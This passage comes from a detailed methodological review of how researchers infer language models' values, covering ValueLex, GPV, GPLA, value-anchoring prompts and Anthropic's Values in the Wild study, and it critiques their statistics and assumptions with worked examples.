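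The few answers in the paper suggest that values were grouped in large part because their names have similar meanings. Baichuan, a Chinese model, lists respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency, which include words from all three dimensions. GPT-3.5 Turbo names fairness alongside accuracy and efficiency, and Mistral Tiny names transparency alongside kindness and empathy. If most answers mix dimensions like this, co-occurrence would only weakly separate the dimensions. Kindness and empathy might then share a group because the words have similar meanings in English, not because models that name one tend to name the other. Publishing the loadings would largely settle whether this happened.

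The number of words is also uncertain. The main text attributes the 197 terms to all 525 respondents, but the appendix attributes them to "aligned" models, the study's name for most of its post-trained models. A separate run on 183 pretrained respondents produced 564 terms. If those respondents were among the 525, the full set should contain at least 564 terms, unless the researchers discarded most of the terms.

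Ye and colleagues later counted 745 unique values in the ValueLex data. They say these come from fine-tuned models, which should exclude the pretrained ones. However, the two published counts add up to 761, so 745 would also be the combined total if 16 terms appeared in both lists. Ye and colleagues count only 5,151 values in total, far fewer than 43,884, so they may have worked from a partly processed version of the data. Until someone reconciles these figures, 197 is best read as the size of the final list, not the number of values that models named.

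### Finishing sentences

To score models on the new dimensions, Biedma and colleagues adapted the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test from 1950. Respondents finish sentences from their opening words, called stems. Psychologists call this a projective test because they expect people to complete the sentences in ways that reflect their own concerns. The format suits pretrained models, which can continue a sentence even if they can't follow instructions.

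The test has 50 stems. Some are very open, such as "I secretly..." and "Other LLMs...". But at least nine are hardly ambiguous because they contain a word from the inventory or a closely related one, including "Being transparent...", "Feeling empathy...", "Knowledge to me is..." and "Patriotism is...". Almost any approving completion of "Being transparent..." will count in favour of Integrity, but a model can approve of transparency when the stem mentions it without giving it much weight elsewhere. The researchers chose stems partly for their potential to bring out every dimension, which improves coverage but makes the test more like the direct questions it was meant to avoid.

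GPT-4 scored each completion on each value. A 6 means that the completion fits the value, a 3 is neutral and a 0 means that it conflicts with the value. The researchers then rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A model's score on value *v* is

*w* = (1 / *SCM*) × Σ φ(*y*, *v*)

*S* is the number of stems, *C* the number of sampling settings, and *M* the number of completions for each stem under each setting. φ(*y*, *v*) is the rescaled score of completion *y* on value *v*, and the sum runs over all completions. If *S*, *C* and *M* were all 2, a model would have eight scores for Competence. If those scores were 6, 5, 3, 3, 4, 3, 6 and 3, the average would be 4.125 and the final score 0.69.

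A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because a model gets it both when half its completions favour a value and half oppose it, and when none of them relates to the value. The pretrained LLaMA 2 that finished "I..." with a question about computer memory would presumably have scored 3 on all six subdimensions for that sentence.

To check GPT-4's scoring, the researchers scored a small set of completions by hand and calculated a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.8. This statistic compares the squared differences between two scorers with those expected by chance:

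κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.8 therefore means that the squared differences averaged a fifth of what chance would produce. This is good agreement and shows that GPT-4 read the sentences much as the researchers did, though the paper doesn't give the number of completions checked. The examples still give some reason to doubt that a completed sentence reveals a value. Tulu 2 finished "I..." by saying it likes to spend its free time reading books and learning new things. A scorer could reasonably count this as Competence, but Tulu 2 has no free time, and the sentence is more likely an imitation of how people describe themselves.

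### What the scores showed

All the models favoured Competence, especially the Self-Competent part. Mistral models and Tulu 2 particularly emphasised it, while Baichuan leaned towards Integrity. GPT-4 scored lower on Character than on the other two dimensions. LLaMA versions varied widely on Competence and Integrity but scored consistently low on Character.

Scores also rose with training. Pretrained models were neutral, models trained to follow instructions scored slightly higher on every subdimension, and aligned models scored higher still. But the instruction-following models were two sizes of Tulu 2, so any difference between them and the aligned models could be peculiar to that model family. The pretrained models' neutral scores don't show that these models lack values, since irrelevant completions would also score as neutral.

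Larger models scored higher on Competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions. Biedma and colleagues suggest that training on more data steers larger models towards better performance, and that the values trade off against each other. But they report no correlation or significance test for this, and they list no size for 11 of the 32 models. Larger models also tend to write more informed sentences, so if GPT-4 scores well-informed completions of "Knowledge to me is..." higher on Competence, the trend could reflect the models' ability instead of their priorities. Rewriting small models' completions in a larger model's style, without changing their content, would help to separate the two.

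These results describe models available in 2023 and early 2024, and developers have changed both the models and their training considerably since then, but ValueLex's dimensions have stayed in use. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used its six subdimensions to score 33 newer models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The accompanying online platform presents ValueLex as "LLMs' Unique Value System", alongside Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations and a list of safety risks. Three of ValueLex's five authors also worked on the platform, so its use of the dimensions isn't independent support for them.

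Instead of sentence stems, the platform uses test questions from a language model optimized to write questions that bring out values and reveal differences between models. This helps users tell models apart, but it probably makes the differences look larger than they would be on ordinary requests. The platform also uses the existing dimensions without retesting them. Any model can receive a score for Competence, even if accuracy and helpfulness do not go together in newer models, and nobody would notice unless they repeated the grouping.

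Yao and colleagues also argue that questionnaires in which models report their own values measure what a model knows about values rather than how it behaves. In their test, LLaMA 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored implausibly high on moral judgments and questionnaires, but much lower when they wrote answers to realistic prompts. The same criticism applies to ValueLex's dimensions, which also come from models' self-reports. Researchers still use the human framework as well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, compares models with people on Schwartz's ten values.

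### Approved answers and missing values

Ye and colleagues, who built a rival inventory, make the most detailed case against ValueLex. They first criticize its use of direct questions. People asked about their values tend to name values that others approve of, and may be unaware of those that guide them only in particular situations. Song and colleagues' results with rewritten questionnaires suggest that post-training may add to this problem in models.

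Ye and colleagues' evidence is less convincing. They searched ValueLex's word list for Schwartz's ten values and found that achievement, self-direction and hedonism were missing. They counted a value as missing if no word on the list had an embedding whose cosine similarity to the value's embedding reached 0.53, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

This test depends heavily on what each value is called. The words that Biedma and colleagues published include "creativity" and "freedom", which Schwartz uses to mark self-direction. The list therefore includes that value, even though the term "self-direction" may have no close match on it. Achievement is harder to judge. Biedma and colleagues see some of it in Competence, but Schwartz meant personal success by social standards, and a model can value accuracy without valuing success. Hedonism does seem to be absent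 from the published words, but this may not be a fault in the method, since a model that writes as an assistant might not value its own pleasure.

Ye and colleagues say that they found all three values by asking indirect questions. Their example for achievement is a model encouraging someone to take a challenging course for the sake of their career, and one for hedonism is a model recommending joyful projects. In both cases the model is advising a user. A careers adviser can encourage ambition without being ambitious, so these examples show which values a model will support in other people. That is worth knowing, perhaps more than a model's description of itself, but it doesn't show that ValueLex missed any of the models' own values.

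### Does co-occurrence have to produce Schwartz's circle?

Ye and colleagues also doubt that words appearing together in a list reveal how values are related. They matched each ValueLex word to the Schwartz value closest in meaning, then measured how often words for different values appeared in the same answers. They reasoned that if co-occurrence revealed these relations, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle would appear together often and opposite ones rarely. Apart from power and achievement, the results mostly contradicted the circle.

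This assumes that models' values have the same structure as people's, which Biedma and colleagues deny. If models organize their values differently, even a perfect method would fail to produce the circle, so the result could be due to either a bad method or an unusual set of values. Finding the circle would have been ambiguous too, because the models could have been reproducing Schwartz's theory.

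The matching is a further problem because every word had to go to one of the ten values, however poor the fit. Achievement appears in the results even though Ye and colleagues had just reported that no word on the list was close to it. "Explainability" and "accessibility" must also each have been matched to one of the ten. With enough poor matches, even a real circle would be hard to see.

For a fairer test, researchers could ask a few thousand people to list their values in a few words, apply the same method, and see whether Schwartz's circle appears. Ratings have already shown roughly what structure to expect in people, so a failure to find it would be evidence against the co-occurrence method itself. Researchers could also split ValueLex's 15 prompts into two sets and check whether each gives the same dimensions. Neither test requires any assumption about how models' values are organized.

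Even without such tests, researchers have good reason to distrust co-occurrence. Unlike a rating, a list shows only whether a respondent named kindness, not how much the respondent values it. If two models each stop after five words, one that ranks kindness sixth and one that doesn't value it at all will both leave it out. Asking models to rank or rate a common set of terms would fix this, but it would bring back some of the response biases that free text avoids.

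### Sixteen versions of one model

Ye and colleagues' last objection, about the 525 respondents, is that changing the temperature or top-p doesn't steer a model towards different values. In the example with accuracy, honesty and courage, the three words keep the same order of likelihood under every setting, so courage never becomes more likely than accuracy. Lower temperatures make the most likely word even more likely, and higher ones let unlikely words through more often. Longer answers can diverge more, since an unusual first word affects what follows. Even so, two settings of one model differ mostly in how much chance affects its answers.

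Counting one model under different settings as separate respondents does little harm to the collection of words. A model that lists the same five values at a low temperature may produce rarer ones at a higher temperature, and ValueLex needed as wide a vocabulary as possible. But it causes problems when the researchers look for dimensions. Suppose Baichuan gives its list of respect, accuracy, fairness, kindness and efficiency under 16 different settings. Accuracy and kindness then appear together in the answers of 16 respondents, which makes the link between them look stronger without adding any information about other models.

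The effective sample is therefore closer to 32 than to 525, and smaller still if the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer alike. Even 525 respondents would provide fewer than three for each of the 197 terms, while Ye and colleagues required at least five data points per value for their own confirmatory factor analysis. Three dimensions would be hard to establish reliably with 32 models, let alone six subdimensions.

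Biedma and colleagues could have averaged each model's answers across its settings before looking for dimensions, which would have made the small sample obvious. They could also have left out one model family at a time to see whether the same groups appeared. Ye and colleagues instead enlarged their sample by instructing models to answer as assistants that want particular things, such as success or safety. These instructions produce much larger differences between respondents, but the researchers choose those differences in advance.

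## Inferring values from answers to other questions

A model that gives advice has to treat some considerations as more important than others, so its advice may reveal its values even when nobody asks about them. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scoring method based on this idea, called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). In February 2025, five of that paper's six authors and two new colleagues published the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA), which uses GPV's scores to build the inventory that competes with ValueLex.

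### From an answer to a score

GPV relies on an old idea in psychology, that people notice what they care about. If a town plans a new park, someone who values pleasure will think of the recreation and someone who values economy will think of the cost. The unit of measurement is a perception, a short value-laden statement that makes sense on its own. A questionnaire item is also a perception, but a psychologist wrote it in advance. GPV takes its perceptions from the respondent's own text, in four steps:

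1. Cut the text into segments of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Have a parser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, split each segment into perceptions.
3. Have an evaluator, a small model called ValueLlama, judge whether each perception is relevant to a value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes the value or could do either.
4. Average the scores for each value.

The score for one perception *s* and one value *v* is

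*w* = *p*(support | *v*, *s*) − *p*(oppose | *v*, *s*)

where the *p*s are the probabilities that the evaluator gives to the two labels. A perception gets no score on a value if the evaluator puts the probability of relevance at 0.5 or less, or if it chooses "either".

Suppose a user asks whether to choose a career they love or one that pays well. In this invented example, the model replies that meaningful work is worth choosing because it fills so much of life, that the job should still pay enough for basic needs, and that the user needn't follow the career their parents expect. The parser finds three perceptions, and the evaluator scores them on three of Schwartz's values:

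| Perception | Self-direction | Security | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful work is worth choosing because it fills so much of life | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | not relevant | not relevant |
| A job should pay enough for basic needs | not relevant | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | not relevant |
| Nobody has to follow the career their parents expect | 0.93 − 0.02 = 0.91 | not relevant | 0.03 − 0.90 = −0.87 |
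| *Average* | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.87 |

Security gets the highest score, although the reply mentions it once and self-direction twice. The average ignores how often a model mentions a value. Ye and colleagues call the result the value's relative importance, but it is closer to a measure of how much the model approves of the value. All 17 models they tested scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on spirituality, and none scored above 0.32 on privacy. These scores probably reflect how rarely the models criticize spirituality, and how often privacy comes up in situations where there are reasons against it, rather than how much the models care about each value.

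### Testing the parser and the evaluator

Four graduate students trained in psychology checked 88 perceptions that the parser had extracted from 20 segments of blogs. On average, they judged that 90% of the perceptions were value-laden and described the author accurately, 96% could not be split further, and 88% made sense on their own. They also estimated that the parser had found 94% of the perceptions in the text. These are good results, but bloggers mostly write about themselves. In advice, it is harder to tell whether a sentence expresses the adviser's values or the user's, and this test did not measure how well the parser makes that distinction.

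Ye and colleagues made the evaluator by training Llama 3 8B on two collections. ValueBench contains about 2,000 items from 44 psychological inventories, covering 453 values. ValuePrism contains situations written by people, with values that a language model judged relevant to them. The researchers held back 50 values and 200 items for testing. The evaluator correctly judged whether an item was relevant to a value 90% of the time, and whether it supported or opposed the value 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%. Always answering "support" would have scored 73% on the second task, because 146 of the 200 items support their value.

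The test items came from psychological questionnaires, as did much of the training data. Psychologists write such items to express a value clearly, but advice is often hedged or involves several values at once. The 90% figure may therefore be too high for the evaluator's usual work. Having people label a few hundred perceptions from models' advice would give a better estimate.

A further check found that 86.8% of 19,910 pairs of a perception and a value pointed in the same direction as the model's average score for that value. The average comes from the same perceptions, so agreement will seldom fall much below half even if a model is inconsistent. Agreement was far above half for benevolence (97%) and achievement (96%), but not for tradition (58%) or hedonism (60%). Achievement scores also rest on much more evidence than power scores, with 7,188 judgements across the 17 models compared with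 201, or about 12 per model.

Ye and colleagues also scored 791 blogs with GPV and with an established dictionary that counts value-related words. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same group ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The researchers concede that these correlations are not strong, but count them as support because they are in the expected direction. With correlations this weak, the methods hardly agree about which bloggers hold which values. This is very little evidence for GPV, though it doesn't show that GPV is wrong, because counting words is a crude method.

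### Advice and questionnaires give different profiles

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models generally favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and score low on power and achievement. It adds that values measured by questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended answers. GPV's results show this difference. All 17 models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on achievement and below zero on conformity. Qwen1.5 72B, for example, scored 0.83 on conformity on the PVQ-40 (scale 0 to 1) but −0.47 under GPV (scale −1 to 1).

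Part of the difference may come from the questions. GPT-4o wrote five for each value, with instructions to use dilemmas and set values against each other. One of its questions for self-direction is whether to follow one's own vision for a project or conform to the team's plan. A reply that favours the vision counts for self-direction and against conformity, so the question itself creates some of the conflict between the two values. A model might favour conformity much more if asked whether to follow a hospital's hygiene rules.

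### GPLA's list of values

GPLA first collects a vocabulary from four sources of text that models wrote:

| Source | Content | Perceptions | Value annotations | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | Advice on questions adapted from questionnaire items | 11,928 | 37,526 | 330 |
| GPV | Answers from the earlier study | 24,179 | 62,762 | 361 |
| BeaverTails | 3,012 responses from a safety dataset | 10,008 | 21,968 | 395 |
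| ValueLex | Values that models named when asked | none | 5,151 | 745 |
| *All four* | | | 127,407 | 1,183 |

For the first three sources, the Kaleido model generated the values behind each perception. Kaleido comes from the same project as ValuePrism and specializes in human values, rights and duties. The researchers then used shared wording and similar embeddings to find and remove duplicates. When two values overlapped, they kept the more frequent one, on the assumption that frequent values matter more. This left 123 of the 1,183 values.

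The vocabulary comes from model text, but it still depends partly on human inventories. ValueBench's questions are questionnaire items turned into requests for advice, such as whether the user should believe in equal rights for everyone. Each of GPV's questions was written to bring out a value from one of four human inventories. These two sources supply 79% of the annotations. If a model writes about loyalty because a questionnaire item asked about loyalty, its answer is weak evidence that loyalty belongs in an inventory of model values.

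ValueLex contributes only 4% of the annotations but 745 of the 1,183 different values. Ye and colleagues criticize ValueLex for asking models directly about their values, yet most of their own initial vocabulary was collected that way. Filtering may have removed many of these terms. A list of which source supplied each of the final 123 would show how many remain.

To check coverage, the researchers took 512 real conversations between people and chatbots, of four types that they expected to involve values. On average, the evaluator found 47.6 of the 123 values relevant to a conversation, and never fewer than six. The researchers conclude that the list is comprehensive. But the evaluator may be applying a very loose standard of relevance, since it judged nearly two-fifths of the values relevant to an average conversation. Schwartz's ten values, which the researchers tested for comparison, covered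 93% of the conversations, and a list twelve times as long has many more chances to match.

### Five factors from 693 respondents

The researchers next prompted a language model to turn each of the 123 values into one request for advice. They put these questions to 33 post-trained models, each under 21 instructions. Each combination of model and instruction counts as a respondent, so there are 693 respondents and 85,239 answers. GPV scored each respondent on every value, using all of the respondent's answers for each score. Principal component analysis then grouped the values whose scores rose and fell together.

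The researchers chose the number of groups using a scree plot, which shows how much variation each successive component accounts for. The curve usually falls steeply and then flattens, and researchers keep the components before it flattens. Here the curve bent at the fifth or sixth component, and the researchers kept five because those had high reliability. They also dropped values that loaded unclearly or lowered reliability. The published loadings cover 92 of the 123 values, so the final system omits 31.

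| Factor | Values | Highest loadings | Alpha | Average correlation implied by alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | equity 0.890, empathy 0.885, teamwork 0.872 | 0.957 | 0.34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | challenge 0.812, boldness 0.804, adventure 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | realism 0.708, order 0.694, responsibility 0.682 | 0.842 | 0.26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | confidence 0.601, impact 0.527, proactivity 0.460 | 0.761 | 0.35 |
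| Rationality | 4 | objectivity 0.705, evidence-based 0.649, logic 0.618 | 0.722 | 0.39 |

Stability (−0.701), conformity (−0.671) and safety (−0.653) load negatively on Risk-Taking.

The alphas pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but they make Social Responsibility look much more coherent than Rationality when it probably isn't. Alpha rises with the number of values in a group. If the values have similar variances,

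α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of values and *r* is their average correlation. Solving for *r* gives the last column of the table. Rationality's four values go together at least as closely as Social Responsibility's 43, and with 43 values at the same average correlation its alpha would be about 0.97. Near-synonyms also help. Rule-Following contains both timeliness and punctuality, as well as legality and law-abiding behaviour.

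The Self-Competence component is less well supported than its alpha suggests. Achievement, recognition and excellence each load on it at 0.455, so it accounts for only 21% of the variation in each value (the square of the loading).

Ye and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals for the alphas, such as 0.952 to 0.961 for Social Responsibility. Intervals that narrow make sense only if all 693 respondents are independent, but the respondents come from just 33 models.

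### The circle and the two sets of prompts

Like Schwartz's values, the five factors seem to form a circle. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with each other and negatively with Risk-Taking. When the researchers fitted a standard statistical model of a circle, Social Responsibility and Rule-Following were close together, and Risk-Taking was opposite Rule-Following. However, this is a weak test of a circular structure because five factors have only ten correlations between them, compared with 45 for Schwartz's ten values.

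To test consistency, the researchers correlated each model's scores on GPV's questions with its scores on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The average correlation across models was 0.87 and the median was 0.945. Most models were very consistent, but Mistral 7B v0.1 had a correlation of only 0.19.

This is useful evidence that a model's profile doesn't depend heavily on the topic, but Ye and colleagues go further and call it consistency in the structure of the values. The test takes the five factors as given and doesn't repeat the component analysis on the second set of prompts, so it can't show whether the same five would appear. It also covers only 17 of the 33 models, all under the default instruction to be a helpful assistant, whereas the factors come mostly from models under other instructions.

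The correlation could also be high because the models all score similarly. If every assistant scores high on Rationality and low on Risk-Taking, one model's scores on the first set of prompts will resemble any other model's scores on the second. Comparing the 0.87 with the average correlation between different models would show how much of it is specific to each model.

### Value-anchoring prompts

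One of the 21 instructions is the default, and the other 20 are value-anchoring prompts, which tell the model to answer as an AI assistant that desires something, such as "being ambitious and successful" or "living in a safe and stable society". Nineteen of these desires correspond to the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the last is animal welfare. Anchored respondents therefore make up 660 of the 693.

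Ye and colleagues give two reasons for anchoring. It covers as much of the range of possible values as they can manage, which changing the temperature would not do. It is also realistic, since companies often instruct models to play particular roles. Both reasons are sensible, though companies are more likely to assign the role of a cheerful travel agent than that of someone who wants authority over others.

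The prompts come from *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, in which Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers in one session could resemble those of a single person. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire under five kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. In the other four, they told the model to answer as a person with a given value; a given age, gender, job and hobby; a short invented biography; or a given name. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each kind of prompt at each of two temperatures.

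The researchers then drew a map for each set of answers, with strongly correlated values close together, and laid it over a map made from the answers of 53,472 people. The table gives the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points, so a lower number means a more human pattern:

| Prompt | Average | Range across models and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.70 | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.40 | 0.15–0.75 |
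| Name | 0.39 | 0.12–0.71 |
| Invented biography | 0.36 | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.15 | 0.10–0.23 |

Anchoring gave the closest match in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature, and tied for closest in another. Under the basic prompt, by contrast, the models' answers varied little between runs and were inconsistent across items for the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for loved ones 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first, respectively.

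This is strong evidence that anchoring changes questionnaire answers in an orderly way. It supports GPLA less directly, because GPLA changed "a person" to "an AI assistant" and collected free text. Rozen and colleagues suggest exploring open-ended answers in later work.

### How anchoring can produce a circle

To study how anchoring works, Rozen and colleagues also arranged the scores by each value's distance from the anchored value around Schwartz's circle. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values on the far side scored lowest. The scores followed a wave-shaped curve for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

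This wave is enough to create a circle by itself. Suppose a value at angle θᵥ on the circle, under an anchor at angle θₐ, gets the score

*x* = *c* + *A* cos(θᵥ − θₐ)

where *c* is the average score and *A* is the strength of the effect. If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values across the anchored respondents is the cosine of the angle between them. It is about 0.95 for neighbours among 19 values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. Differences between models do not enter into this calculation. One model under 19 anchors would produce the same circle as 33 models.

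GPLA's circle of factors is much weaker evidence about models than it appears, because the researchers chose anchors from all around Schwartz's circle, and those anchors should produce a pattern of neighbours and opposites. However, a perfect wave would give only two components, so the anchors' circular arrangement can't account for all five factors.

### Differences that the researchers put there

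Anchoring can also reverse the relationship between two values. In this invented example, three models receive scores for boldness and stability under three instructions. Each cell lists the boldness score first.

| Model | No anchor | Wants an exciting life | Wants a safe society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 |
| C | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.8 |

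Without anchors, boldness and stability are perfectly positively correlated across the three models, because model B scores highest on both and model C lowest. Across all nine respondents, the correlation is −0.88. The analysis would therefore produce a single dimension with boldness at one end and stability at the other, although the three models don't differ in that way. The instructions account for 94% of the variation in boldness, and the models for 6%.

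Ye and colleagues don't report the corresponding shares for their own data, but their two largest factors suggest that the instructions matter a great deal, because both match the anchors. Risk-Taking has adventure, change and autonomy at one end and stability, conformity, safety and tradition at the other. The anchors include self-direction and stimulation on one side and security, conformity and tradition on the other. Social Responsibility matches the anchors for caring, justice, tolerance and nature.

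Rationality is harder to trace to the anchors because none of them mentions evidence, logic or neutrality. It may be the best candidate for a dimension on which the models themselves differ. But an assistant that desires pleasure or power is less neutral than one with no particular desire, so the factor could reflect how fully each model takes on its role. If so, Rationality scores should be clearly higher under the default instruction than under most of the anchors, which would be easy to check.

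The best defence of GPLA is that each anchor includes only one desire. If the anchor is about wanting an exciting life and the model's support for stability falls, the model has connected the two itself. The factors summarize many such connections. This is a real finding about models, but it concerns how they play characters with human values. The connections may well come from human writing in the training data, which Rozen and colleagues suggest as one possible source. Similarly, a novelist could write convincing letters from an adventurer and a bureaucrat, but a factor analysis of the letters would reveal little about the novelist's own values.

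Prompts that don't come from a theory of values would make the result more convincing. The jobs, hobbies and biographies in Rozen and colleagues' prompts also create varied respondents, and are closer to the roles that companies ask models to play. If the same five factors appeared with those prompts, Schwartz's list could not be their source.

### The evaluator's own associations

The evaluator could make values appear related even without anchors. GPV scores all 123 values from the same sentences, and a sentence that supports equality will almost always support equity too, so the two values will correlate across respondents regardless of what the respondents are like. ValueLex grouped words partly by similarity of meaning, and GPLA may be doing the same less explicitly.

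In Ye and colleagues' GPV study of 17 models, GPV's scores matched Schwartz's circle better than questionnaire scores did. The questionnaire scores almost all correlated positively, as they would if some models simply gave higher answers, but centring them didn't produce the circle. The researchers suggest that GPV did better partly because ValueLlama had learned in training how values are related. They treat this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure human values. It is a serious problem for an inventory meant to discover how models' values are organized, because the organization may come from ValueLlama instead of the models being measured.

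Researchers could measure the effect by assigning all the perceptions to the 693 respondents at random and repeating the analysis. The respondents would then differ only by chance, so any factors that remained would come from the way the evaluator scores sentences. They could also score equity from one half of the answers and equality from the other half, so that no sentence counts towards both.

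### What an analysis of unprompted models would need

One alternative is to drop the anchors and analyse each model once, under the default instruction. GPLA's data would then have 33 respondents for 123 values. With so few respondents, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. The 123 values form 7,503 pairs, so about 375 would reach that level by chance. Under the researchers' rule of at least five data points per value, 33 models would be enough for six values, while the final 92 values would need 460 models and the full list would need 615.

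The models would also have to be reasonably independent. Seven of the 33 are versions of Qwen1.5 and four are versions of Tulu 2, and models from one family share much of their training. A dimension that mainly separates Qwen from the other models would reflect one developer more than language models in general.

More models would not help if their scores were too noisy to tell them apart. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which draws on about 150,000 model queries, the researchers found that advanced models converge on a narrow set of values while any one model's answers vary when they repeat a question. The reliability of a model's average score depends on both kinds of variation:

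reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*)

*B* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance between one model's answers, and *n* is the number of answers. If models typically differ by 0.05 and one model's answers by 0.2, then *B* is 0.0025 and *W* is 0.04. A single answer then has a reliability of 0.06, and reaching 0.8 takes 64 answers per value. These figures are invented, but models do differ this little on some values in GPV's results. Achievement scores, for example, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.97 across 17 models.

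Power scores varied much more, from −0.59 to 0.45, mainly because of small models. The Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters were the only ones to score above zero, and the three larger Qwen1.5 models all scored below −0.3. Small models may favour power, or they may write less careful advice that the evaluator scores as favouring it. An unprompted analysis would therefore need to compare models of similar ability, because differences in writing quality could otherwise look like differences in values.

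An easier check uses data that Ye and colleagues already have. For each of the 21 instructions, they could subtract the 33 models' average score on each value, then repeat the component analysis on what remains. In the example with boldness and stability, this removes everything that the anchors added and restores the correlation of 1. It would not make the 693 respondents independent, and models that follow instructions more closely would still stand out. But if the five factors then disappeared, the instructions' average effects would be their most likely source.

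## Extracting and grouping values from conversations

Ye and colleagues chose GPLA's questions and told most of their respondents what to value. Ordinary conversations avoid both problems, because users bring the questions and no researcher tells the model what to value. In 2025, Huang, Durmus and colleagues published the first large inventory built from such conversations in *Values in the Wild*. They worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so they could study people's everyday conversations with Claude.

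### Which conversations count

The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that free and paying users had on Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91% of the main sample, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted the conversations by how much judgment they required:

| Level | Example request | Kept |
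|---|---|---|
| Purely objective | What is the capital of France? | No |
| Mostly objective | Debug this function | No |
| Mostly subjective | Plan a two-week trip to Italy | Yes |
| Purely subjective | Should I become a vegetarian? | Yes |

The filter left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers checked 90 of its decisions and agreed with 97.8% of them. The filter is sensible, since a model has little room to express values when it names a capital city, but it affects the results. Accuracy, for example, would probably rank higher if the factual questions had been kept.

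### From a conversation to a list of values

Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. They identify values from the model's replies and make no claim about what happens inside the model. A consideration can therefore count as a value even if it appears in only one conversation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant supports the user's values, promotes a value through its own choices, raises a consideration that the user hadn't mentioned, or redirects a request. It wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then named each value in one to four words, without a fixed list. If a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, Claude 3.5 Sonnet might record "personal agency".

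In one published example, a user asks a chatbot to shorten a cluttered product title for an online shop, and the chatbot does so. The extractor lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as values. It would have listed the same four for almost any adequate reply, and the user had asked for a short, clear title.

The researchers also ran a stricter prompt that counted only values the assistant stated outright and ignored the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. For the product title, it found none. Across the conversations, the two prompts gave very different results for the commonest values:

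| Value | Shown or stated | Stated only |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | 0.8% or less |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | 0.8% or less |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The percentages are shares of conversations, so most of the helpfulness and professionalism in the inventory is the extractor's description of ordinary good service. Huang and colleagues considered removing these values but kept them because service makes up so much of what an assistant does. That choice is defensible, but it means that a high rank for helpfulness mostly reflects Claude's routine work as an assistant.

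Another difficulty is that models write text on other people's behalf. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion shapes the reply and so fits the definition, but it may not be Claude's own value. The researchers acknowledge that their method tends to blur this distinction, especially for material such as marketing copy.

### How far people agree with the labels

Human reviewers judged the extracted values acceptable in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). This was a fairly easy test, because reviewers saw the extractor's list and reasoning before deciding whether the list covered the values they would have thought of, and people are more likely to accept a plausible list than to produce the same one independently. The researchers didn't measure whether the six reviewers agreed with each other, which they list as a limitation.

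*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) helps to fill this gap. The researchers used the same extraction prompt with an open Mistral model, then took 100 responses for each of 15 values and asked three people to look for the value the model had found among three distractors. On average, at least one of the three people chose the model's value 77% of the time. The figure was 99% for violence, 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. In 46% of cases, no label was chosen by all three people.

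The weaker extractor probably explains some of the shortfall, but it doesn't explain the disagreement among the annotators. Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it from any chatbot and notice it only when there is an unusual amount. Huang and colleagues' reviewers had similar trouble telling ordinary helpfulness from exceptional helpfulness. The most common values in the inventory are therefore probably among the least certain.

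Using Claude as the extractor adds to the uncertainty. Its developers trained it to be helpful, so it may be quick to see helpfulness in a conversation. Huang and colleagues point out that it may also understand the principles behind its own replies better than another model would. Running the prompt with another developer's model on a public collection of conversations would show how much the results depend on the extractor.

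### 3,307 values in five domains

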